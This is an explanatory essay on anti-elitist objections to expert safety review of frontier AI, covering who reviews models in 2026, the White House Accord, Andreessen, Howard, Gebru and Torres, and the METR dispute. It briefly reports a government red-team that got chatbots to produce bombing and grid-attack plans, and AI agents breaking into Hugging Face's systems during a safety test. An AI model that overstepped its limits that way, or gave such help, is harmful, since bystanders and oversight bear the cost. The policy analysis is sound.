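# Anti-elitist arguments against expert safety review of AI

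## What safety review of AI is, and what anti-elitism means

Anti-elitist arguments against expert safety review of AI hold that a small group of unelected specialists should not decide which AI systems everyone else may use. In a safety review, technical specialists examine an AI system before or after its release to judge whether its risks are acceptable. Critics have raised the anti-elitist objection against company safety teams, private testing organisations and government institutes, and similar objections have a long history in disputes over nuclear power, medicines and online speech. The objection is about who has the authority to decide, so a critic can agree with the specialists about the risks and still object to their role.

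### What a review does

Most reviews concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether a model could work on a task for hours without help, break into a computer network, or help a person make a pathogen. Others examine tendencies, such as whether the model deceives the people overseeing it or goes beyond its instructions. Testers also attack the safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

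*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an attack on chatbot safeguards by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. Its investigators posed as would-be attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. This is strong evidence that the safeguards fail against patient people. It is weaker evidence of real-world danger, because carrying out an attack takes more than a plan, and the result doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have found in a library.

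In a typical review of a new model, testers choose tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about. They run the model on these tasks many times inside an isolated computer system, since the same model can fail once and succeed the next time. They then compare the scores with a threshold, which the developer has often written down in advance along with the safeguards it will add if a model crosses it. Developers usually publish a summary of the results when the model comes out, and outside evaluators (people or bodies outside the development team who test a system and report on its risks) may publish their own. Government testers may share their results only with the company and their own government.

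Somebody then has to decide what to do, because a finding that a model gives real help to a novice in a laboratory does not settle whether the public should have it anyway. The people who make the finding usually do not make that decision, and much of the quarrel over "experts deciding for everyone" depends on which group a critic means.

### Who reviews frontier models, and who can stop one

At the end of 2026, only the company that built a model can stop it before release in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The European Commission can force a model off the European market afterwards. Other reviewers in those places test, advise and publish. In China, regulators can hold up the launch of public services that could sway opinion, because the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require these services to pass a security assessment and register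 with the authorities.

The companies' own safety teams see the most of a model, since they work with it for months before any outsider does, but they answer to managers who want to sell it. Managers do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new one on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The company did not need an outside body's agreement, and no such body could have required the halt.

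Outside evaluation of AI is a young profession. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditors who work on behalf of the companies whose systems they examine, which creates problems including conflicts of interest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose independence is disputed, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), and it kept the right to redact confidential material and to ask for delays. These evaluators influence companies through publicity, since a bad report can embarrass a company into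 delaying a release.

The US government's AI testing centre is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name many people still use. The newest name fits a September 2026 order from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and its testing is voluntary for companies and secret from the public. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh campaigns for binding rules, and the comparison favours that case because the drug regulator handles far more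 products, but $10 million is still very little for examining systems this complex.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does comparable work. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and it tests models by agreement with the companies.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model.

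California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety procedures, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Under the act, the attorney general can seek penalties from developers that don't comply but cannot delay a launch. CalMatters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators and one creating a public registry of evaluators.

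Several proposals would give reviewers much more power. Kornbluh lists a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy under which government-assigned testers would check models before release, or before wide use inside the company. A proposal in an expert report that Newsom commissioned would let California order the shutdown of a dangerous model. In the United States at least, anyone who objects to outside experts holding a veto over AI is objecting to plans like these, not to present practice.

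### The White House Accord and the Standards Authority

The arrangement American leaders chose in 2026 leaves safety review with the industry. It followed a run of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed what the press calls the White House Accord. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

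The signatories promised to run internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they stay within bounds, and to give the staff running those controls enough authority. They also promised to have an independent external auditor check that the controls work and a board committee read the results. The text allows for later laws. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to.

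Nobody enforces the accord on AI standards between Trump and top AI leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the commitments were voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The signatories agreed to deadlines two months later, when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Jay Clayton, the director of national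 intelligence, chairs the task force, so a public official is at least tracking the deadlines. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that missed every deadline would break no law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would launch by early 2027. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and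 can fine them or bar them from the trade. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. The AI companies' body would have no government overseer, and nobody has set out its enforcement powers, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026).

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays more of what insiders told The Information. The Authority would support testing by third parties before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself, how it would divide the work with the government's centre, or who must join. Some members thought the centre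 had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to join in the first round, and some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

According to the same account, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with government involvement, and White House staff drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This left the planned body in the hands of private specialists, without oversight by an elected government.

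### Anti-elitism and its neighbours

Anti-elitism is the view that a small privileged group holds power it should not have over everyone else. The privilege may be money, office, family or knowledge, and a person can resent one kind of elite while relying on another. Kornbluh, for example, makes an anti-elitist complaint when she writes that voters are tired of "tech titans living by different rules". In the same essay, she wants technical and national security experts to set the standards and an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply them.

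Populism is narrower than anti-elitism. The political scientist Cas Mudde, in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), defined it as an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and antagonistic groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. This adds two claims to anti-elitism: that the division is moral, and that the people want the same thing. A scientist who thinks billionaires have far too much influence over AI, but also thinks that the public is divided about AI and that parliaments, courts and hearings should work through those disagreements, is an anti-elitist but not a populist. Mudde calls her outlook pluralism and treats it as one of populism's two opposites. The other is elitism, which makes the same moral division but considers the elite good and the people bad.

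Technocracy means rule by technical experts, or the delegation of particular decisions to them. Daniele Caramani's *Will vs. Reason* (2017) argues that technocracy and populism, though they sound like opposites, both assume that society has a single common interest, which populists identify through the people's will and technocrats through expert reasoning, and that neither has much patience with parties bargaining over it. A populist may therefore trust engineers. Andrej Babiš, the Czech billionaire and prime minister, campaigned against a corrupt political class by promising to run the state like a firm, and some political scientists call his style technocratic populism. Trump's remarks after the signing of the Accord were somewhat similar. Duball quotes him as saying that the models were "very complex" and that it was hard for somebody from outside to get into them. He concluded that the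 builders could be trusted to police themselves.

The philosopher David Estlund introduced the word epistocracy for rule by those who know most. In an epistocracy, people get more political power because they know more. In ordinary technocracy, elected politicians hand a decision to specialists on stated terms and can take it back, as when a parliament lets a central bank set interest rates. Until 1950 Britain had a small element of epistocracy, because graduates of certain universities had a second vote, for members of parliament who represented the universities. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan discusses a modern version closer to safety review, in which a council of people who had passed a demanding competence test could veto laws but not make them. A government tester who can block a model under an Act is a technocratic official, because the legislature may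 amend the Act. Critics who are tempted to call this epistocracy overlook the legislature's power to change the tester's authority.

Anti-intellectualism is different from anti-elitism. The historian Richard Hofstadter described it in *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963) as resentment and suspicion of the life of the mind and of the people who seem to represent it. A voter who admires a tycoon's wealth, wants him to have more power and sneers at professors is anti-intellectual but not anti-elitist. Conversely, Estlund is a professor who grants that some people know better than others about politics but denies that this gives them any right to rule.

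### Experts, these experts, and their powers

Someone who says that experts should not decide about AI may be objecting to expertise, to the particular experts, or to their authority, and different facts are relevant to each objection.

An objection to experts as such is the claim that nobody has special insight into how dangerous a model is, or at least none worth deferring to. Replacing one set of testers with another would not answer it. The claim should be judged by the testers' record, especially whether their tests predicted later trouble. That record is mixed so far, since the attack on Hugging Face took place during a safety test, and causing a break-in reflects badly on the people running the test. But anyone who rejects expert testing needs a better way to find out whether a model will help with a pathogen, and ordinary use would reveal that only after the harm was done.

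Others accept that expertise exists but distrust the particular people who claim it. They may object to who pays the evaluators or to how few evaluators there are. 李 lists Paul Christiano among the people the Standards Authority's planners had considered as scientific advisers. Christiano already sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US government's testing centre. It is fair to worry about one man holding positions at a developer, the government's tester and perhaps the industry's regulator, even if he is excellent in every role. That is a reason to add reviewers with different employers and funders, but not to abandon review.

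A critic can also accept that the testers are competent and honest but object to their powers. This objection is about legitimacy, which depends on who appointed the testers, what law limits them, and who can overrule or dismiss them. It has little force against outside evaluators, because they cannot stop a release. It applies somewhat more to the European Commission, though the Commission acts under a law that elected bodies passed. The executives of the American companies have the most unchecked power over releases, since they decide alone and voters cannot remove them. A critic of unelected power over AI who attacks the evaluators but not the executives has to explain why.

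## The argument step by step, and who makes it about AI

Critics who object to the evaluators and leave the executives alone may have good reasons, but they seldom state the step where those reasons belong. In full, the anti-elitist argument against expert review of AI goes like this:

1. The people who review AI systems are few and alike, and no public chose them.
2. Their findings in effect decide what everyone else may build, use or be exposed to.
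3. Those decisions rest on value judgments, and expertise gives nobody special standing to make value judgments.
4. Such decisions are legitimate only if the public authorises them and can hold the people who make them to account.
5. The public has not authorised this review and cannot hold the reviewers to account.
6. So the review is illegitimate.
7. So governments and companies should weaken it or get rid of it.

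Step 6 follows if the steps before it are true. Critics usually add that the reviewers are few and alike, and spend much of their effort on this point, but the step doesn't depend on it. Ten thousand reviewers from every walk of life would fail the test in step 4 as badly as a dozen friends from San Francisco if nobody had authorised them and nobody could dismiss them. The complaint that reviewers are few and alike is mostly about the quality of a review, since similar people tend to overlook the same dangers. That is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't make the review illegitimate.

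Step 2 depends heavily on the words "in effect". Evaluators who can only publish a report have influence but do not decide what anyone may use. If a law attached consequences to their findings, they would be helping to make that decision. Step 3 is easier to accept. Testers can measure how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but that measurement can't settle how much of that help is acceptable in a model that thousands of honest chemists also use.

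### The missing premise

Step 7 does not follow from step 6. If townspeople learn that their magistrate took office without a proper appointment, they have a reason to appoint one properly. They would need a different reason to close the court, such as that the town would do better without a magistrate.

The missing premise about AI must therefore be that whoever decides once the review is gone has a better right to decide than the evaluators, or at least decides better. In the United States, the AI companies' executives would decide, and steps 1 to 5 apply to them at least as well as to the evaluators.

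The best defence of treating the two groups differently is that only a board coerces people. It stops everybody from using a model it blocks, while a company that releases a model forces nobody to use it. On this view, step 4 applies only to people who can forbid things, and a firm needs no more authorisation to sell a chatbot than a baker needs to sell bread. The argument is decent when only the customer is at risk, but it fails for bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and a stranger could make a pathogen with a chatbot's help.

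People who accept everything up to step 6 can still want very different remedies. Deregulatory critics want to remove or shrink the review, participatory critics want to keep it and give the public a say, and independence critics want other people to do the reviewing. Because all of them talk about elites, the remedy a speaker proposes is a better guide to which version of the argument they are making than their vocabulary is.

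### Andreessen's two essays

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an early deregulatory version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He borrowed the labels "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined them in 1983. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists sincerely fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

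Andreessen argued on the site of a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, that people should discount what AI safety researchers say because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them "to be doomers". He called concern about AI risk a cult. He also warned that a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" was trying to decide what AI may say, and he told readers who favoured such limits that most people in the world didn't agree with them.

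This is the angriest form of step 1, and the claim about most people came without evidence. Americans lean the other way on regulation in general. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a majority of adults worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

Andreessen conceded in the same essay that questioning motives isn't enough and that the arguments should be answered on their merits. His answer was that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. His argument depends mostly on that premise, because if there is no danger, review is a waste of time whoever carries it out, and the question of legitimacy doesn't arise. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be alive to do damage, so the toaster comparison is a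 poor guide to what needs testing. His remedy was to let companies build as fast as they can while the government refuses to protect any cartel of approved vendors. The demand that the government not protect a cartel is fair, and a supporter of review could accept it.

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October 2023, with a list of enemies. Fortune (2023) quoted the entry on the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he described as "unelected, and unaccountable" and as "playing God with everyone else's lives". Here the complaint is about accountability. Within days, Dave Karpf's *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* pointed out that Andreessen had sat on Facebook's board, invested in many of the industry's biggest successes and belonged to the elite by any sensible definition. This doesn't refute him, since a member of one elite can be right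 about another, but it makes it harder for him to leave investors and founders off his list of enemies.

### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

The most developed deregulatory text, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), appeared between Andreessen's two. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, and helped invent the method of training a general language model first and then adapting it to particular tasks. In the essay, he set out to find the weak points of a newly published white paper.

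*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), that white paper, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, scrutiny by outside experts, and a supervisory authority that could punish or license developers. It proposed that a model's release should depend on its assessed risk. A chatbot that can answer school biology questions would need no extra restrictions, while a model that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by investors in those companies.

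His case has several premises, and they build on one another.

He starts by claiming that these models are general-purpose devices, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can certify that a general model will never do harm, just as nobody can certify that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT instead.

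That arrangement divides people into two classes. Those inside the company have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they can study the model, retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one. Everyone else can only use the service the company provides. Howard thinks the gap would widen, because better AI helps its owners make better AI.

Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, ambitious people will not accept being denied access. Some will steal the weights or bribe an employee. Others will spend the $100 million or so that he thought a leading model cost in 2023, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. The rest will work their way into the companies and government departments that control access. He thinks the technology would therefore end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. To prevent this, governments would have to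 police computing everywhere, down to personal computers. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who had studied how to monitor AI chips and who co-wrote the white paper, calling that degree of surveillance "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Howard thinks licensing makes all of this worse because it leaves an "undemocratic licensing board having the final say" over who may build the technology. Such a board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and the companies it regulated would have a strong incentive to capture it.

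Howard considers two futures. In one, AI turns out to be useful but limited. Licensing would then be unnecessary and might give some companies a protected market. He calls this a shame but says "we can live with it". In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and licensing would concentrate that power in a few hands, perhaps permanently. Licensing would therefore do far more harm in the future its supporters designed it for.

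For the second future, Howard counts only the harm from licensing. He also needs to count the harm from giving an extremely powerful model to everybody, including people who want to kill at random. He answers that most people are not "Bad Guys", and that defenders would be safer if all of them had the full power of AI too. He supports this with research on "elite panic", the tendency of officials to expect ordinary people to behave badly in a disaster when they mostly behave well. But that research is about the average person, and a reviewer can think highly of the average person and still worry that one in ten million would use the model to start a pandemic.

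Whether the defenders in Howard's argument would win depends on the kind of attack. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but a new virus spreads while scientists are still working on the vaccine. Anderljung and colleagues said they were unsure about this balance between attack and defence. It matters more to Howard's conclusion than his arguments about democracy do.

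### Replies to Howard

Howard wrote that the white paper "fails to address" the concentration of power, and added in a footnote that he had not seen the problem mentioned anywhere. This is too harsh, because Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a licensing regime could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new authority, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could come to share industry's views. They also wanted evaluations that involve hard trade-offs to rest on "a decision-making process grounded in legitimate sources of governance", which is roughly step 4. But they gave each of these problems only one paragraph. Their remedies for centralisation were action against abuses of market dominance and wide access to low-risk systems, and neither closes the gap between people who hold the weights and people who rent a service, which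 worried Howard most.

Another reply is that wide access to AI is different from public control over decisions about it, a distinction Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues made in *Democratising AI* (2023). A company that publishes its model's weights widens access, but it also makes an irreversible choice for everyone who will live with the results. By the standard of step 4, a release decided by one chief executive is no more democratic than a licensing board's refusal, and a legislature can at least abolish the board.

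Howard's alternative was to regulate the use of models, not their development, arguing that a model does nothing until somebody connects it to something. He refined this a year later during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished releasing a model (handing over its weights and code) from deploying it (running a system that uses it), and wanted laws to cover only deployment. To show why nobody can vouch for a released model, he described Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answer to a researcher's question about Taiwan matched Beijing's position. Other developers retrained it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version's answer described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status.

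The example can support either side. Reviewing a model before release looks pointless to Howard if a few hours of retraining can undo whatever the reviewer approved. A supporter of review can conclude from the same fact that checking only does any good before release. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned this way when they advised developers to hold weights back until release seemed safe enough, so that developers could still withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

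Howard's 2024 version fits the events of 2026 better than the original does. In 2023 he wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, but the attack on Hugging Face came out of a developer's own testing, before any customer was involved. By 2024 he was counting internal use as deployment and saying that the law should treat it the same way, so his later rule would cover the attack. To enforce that rule, though, somebody with enough technical skill to understand what the agents were doing would have to go inside the company, so his own proposal would need expert review.

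Howard never ruled out safety review entirely. His 2023 essay calls for disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and for advance safety checks and audits for some kinds of connection. It also calls for more technical capacity in government and the involvement of affected communities. Six weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Seth Lazar is also a leading voice for the participatory version of the argument, and he and Howard disagree mostly about what to do next.

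Later events have weakened one of Howard's supporting claims. He wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Howard also thought that volunteers pooling their gaming computers would make limits on computing power unenforceable, but no leading model has yet come from such a group.

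Howard's fear of concentration has proved more accurate, although he was wrong about the cause. The United States never created a licensing board, and a handful of companies control its strongest models anyway. Howard had named some of the reasons himself, such as Google's data and its own chips. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is the closest thing to the captured regulator he described, but no government is imposing it on them.

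Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) took the essay well beyond software, passing its summary on to an audience of economists with the words "let us not forget these basic truths". Programmers still make Howard's argument about access. Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer, wrote in June 2026 that companies had trained their models on public works and then blocked open-source attempts to learn from those models, though he allowed that some restrictions may be defensible. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the choice in Howard's terms, as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but adds a drawback he played down, that open weights leave nobody able to keep the model from criminals.

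### The argument reaches the White House

Howard's worry about capture became government policy in 2025, without most of his reasoning. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he put "AI opportunity" ahead of "AI safety". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, reported that Vance conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Vance argued from growth and market power, and said little about who has the right to decide. He didn't need to say more, because an elected government's decision not to set up a review passes the test in step 4.

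Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, criticized Anthropic at a technology fair in Paris in June 2025. He said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. He added that anyone who wants safe AI should develop it in the open. Amodei denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI. Even if Huang were right that Anthropic wanted to keep out its rivals, that would be a reason to distrust its lobbying and to prefer testers who don't work for it.

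David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the charge more specific that October. He accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that Sacks later blamed the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes some veterans of the Biden administration. In September 2026 he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season. The funding is documented and fair to scrutinize. Coordination is a much bigger claim, and anyone making it has to explain why the warnings grew louder just after AI agents had broken into a real company's systems.

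Trump made the broadest version of the argument. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that won't happen (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

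Basu observes that the dispute gave Trump a familiar opponent, an elite class of experts telling him no. This is populism in Mudde's sense, and it gives its own answer to step 4. Voters elected the president and can hold him to account, and they can do neither with METR's staff. But a president can't find out by himself whether a model will help somebody make a weapon, so a strong president who took the job seriously would want testers who report to him.

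Trump and Sacks also contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks said Anthropic lobbied for the rules because they would help it. Both could be right only if the rules would ruin most of the industry and spare one company, and neither man has shown that. Some of the requests also fit poorly with a plan to escape oversight. Stanciuc reports that Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to slow development. The signatories were asking for the public authorisation that is missing according to step 5.

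Two weeks after his posts, Trump signed the White House Accord. The experts kept their work, and they went on reporting to the companies.

### Opening the review to the public

Participatory critics accept that somebody has to test the models. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, wrote *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in the journal Science in July 2023. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count, which harms matter and which values a safe system should follow. They asked for public debate on those questions and on whether anyone should try to build the most powerful systems at all.

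That is step 3 almost word for word, but Lazar and Nelson were asking for more scrutiny of AI companies. They thought a narrow technical idea of safety would miss harm from how companies and governments use AI, and they wanted social scientists and affected people to take part. Their editorial did not explain how a public debate would decide on a particular model in the weeks before its release, though an editorial has little space for procedure.

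Trade unions and campaigners made a more practical complaint that autumn, about the guest list for the British government's first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than a hundred organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most.

Public anger in 2026 is mostly about executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant on critics who see billionaire AI executives as "all but unaccountable to democratic constraints". The article advises the AI safety movement to build a broad coalition out of that frustration, because protests with carefully hedged demands attract few people. Deregulatory critics use the complaint about an unaccountable elite against the reviewers, but the same complaint is leading other people to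 demand tighter control of the companies. These people share Howard's worry about unelected power but want roughly the opposite of what Andreessen wants.

### Replacing the reviewers

Critics on the left often accept that AI needs outside control but distrust the people who have offered to provide it. The best-known account is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity or its distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and supplied much of the money and many of the ideas behind the race to build general AI. On their account, the people who build the systems and the people who warn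 about them come from the same small circle.

They also make an engineering argument that starts from the same premise as Howard's. A tester can check a bridge or a drug because it has a stated purpose and known conditions of use. A system meant to do any task has neither, so nobody can test it properly. Howard concludes that regulators should stop trying to certify the models and let everyone have them. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should stop building them and instead make systems for specific tasks, which people can test.

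Nathalie Maréchal updated the argument in September 2026 with *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal 2026), which describes the big technology companies as in thrall to an "AI cult" that wants to replace democracy with the rule of oligarchs. She admits that some colleagues in civil society find the TESCREAL acronym off-putting and says they can use other terms. Her main example is Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and is not a safety reviewer, so the essay gives stronger evidence against the people who build AI than against those who review it. Three years earlier, Andreessen had also called concern about AI risk a cult, but he was referring to people who wanted to restrain the companies.

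Reviewers' shared belief system can explain which tests they choose to run, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong. People who fear extinction will first check whether a model helps users make pathogens or shows signs of escaping control, and they may give less attention to discrimination or the treatment of workers. Adding reviewers with other concerns would help correct this imbalance, whether or not Gebru and Torres are right about where the ideas came from. METR has also been suspected of being a closed circle because of its staff's connections with effective altruism.

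Step 4 is the hardest for independence critics. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations. An institute like hers can criticise a developer without risking its income, which a company's own safety team cannot do. But its researchers have no mandate from voters either, so anyone who rejects the present evaluators for that reason would still need a legislature to appoint the new ones.

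## Are the reviewers a closed circle? The dispute over METR

METR, a nonprofit evaluator that no legislature had appointed, was at the centre of the dispute over AI review in the autumn of 2026. Its critics said that it shared friends, donors and beliefs with Anthropic, the company it was about to review. If they were right, step 1 of the anti-elitist argument holds for the best-known reviewer. Most critics took step 2, that the reviewers in effect decide for everyone else, for granted.

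### From a proposal to a campaign

Dario Amodei set off the dispute in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of "embedded" evaluators, such as METR, lasting, employee-like access. The team would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to it whether or not its rivals followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI on 12 September.

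The attacks began within days, while President Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax. Their main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took off in the 2010s around causes such as malaria and farm animals, and its donors later paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

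On 15 September the New York Post attacked METR by name. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026) called its staff "woke elitists" and traced the group back to leading effective altruists. The next day an X post, *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants* (Eagleman, 2026), complained that the group was neither Congress nor the voters. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the charge to other organisations that warn about AI. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) likened the evaluators to the experts who had policed social media.

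*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR's spokesperson answered the narrower claims by saying that METR takes no funding from frontier companies. It also reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Among the proposed alternatives, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other, and a former Trump adviser suggested that the programmer John Carmack, who is unelected like the existing evaluators, step in.

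Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has used its right to redact material, and whether a finding depends on that material.

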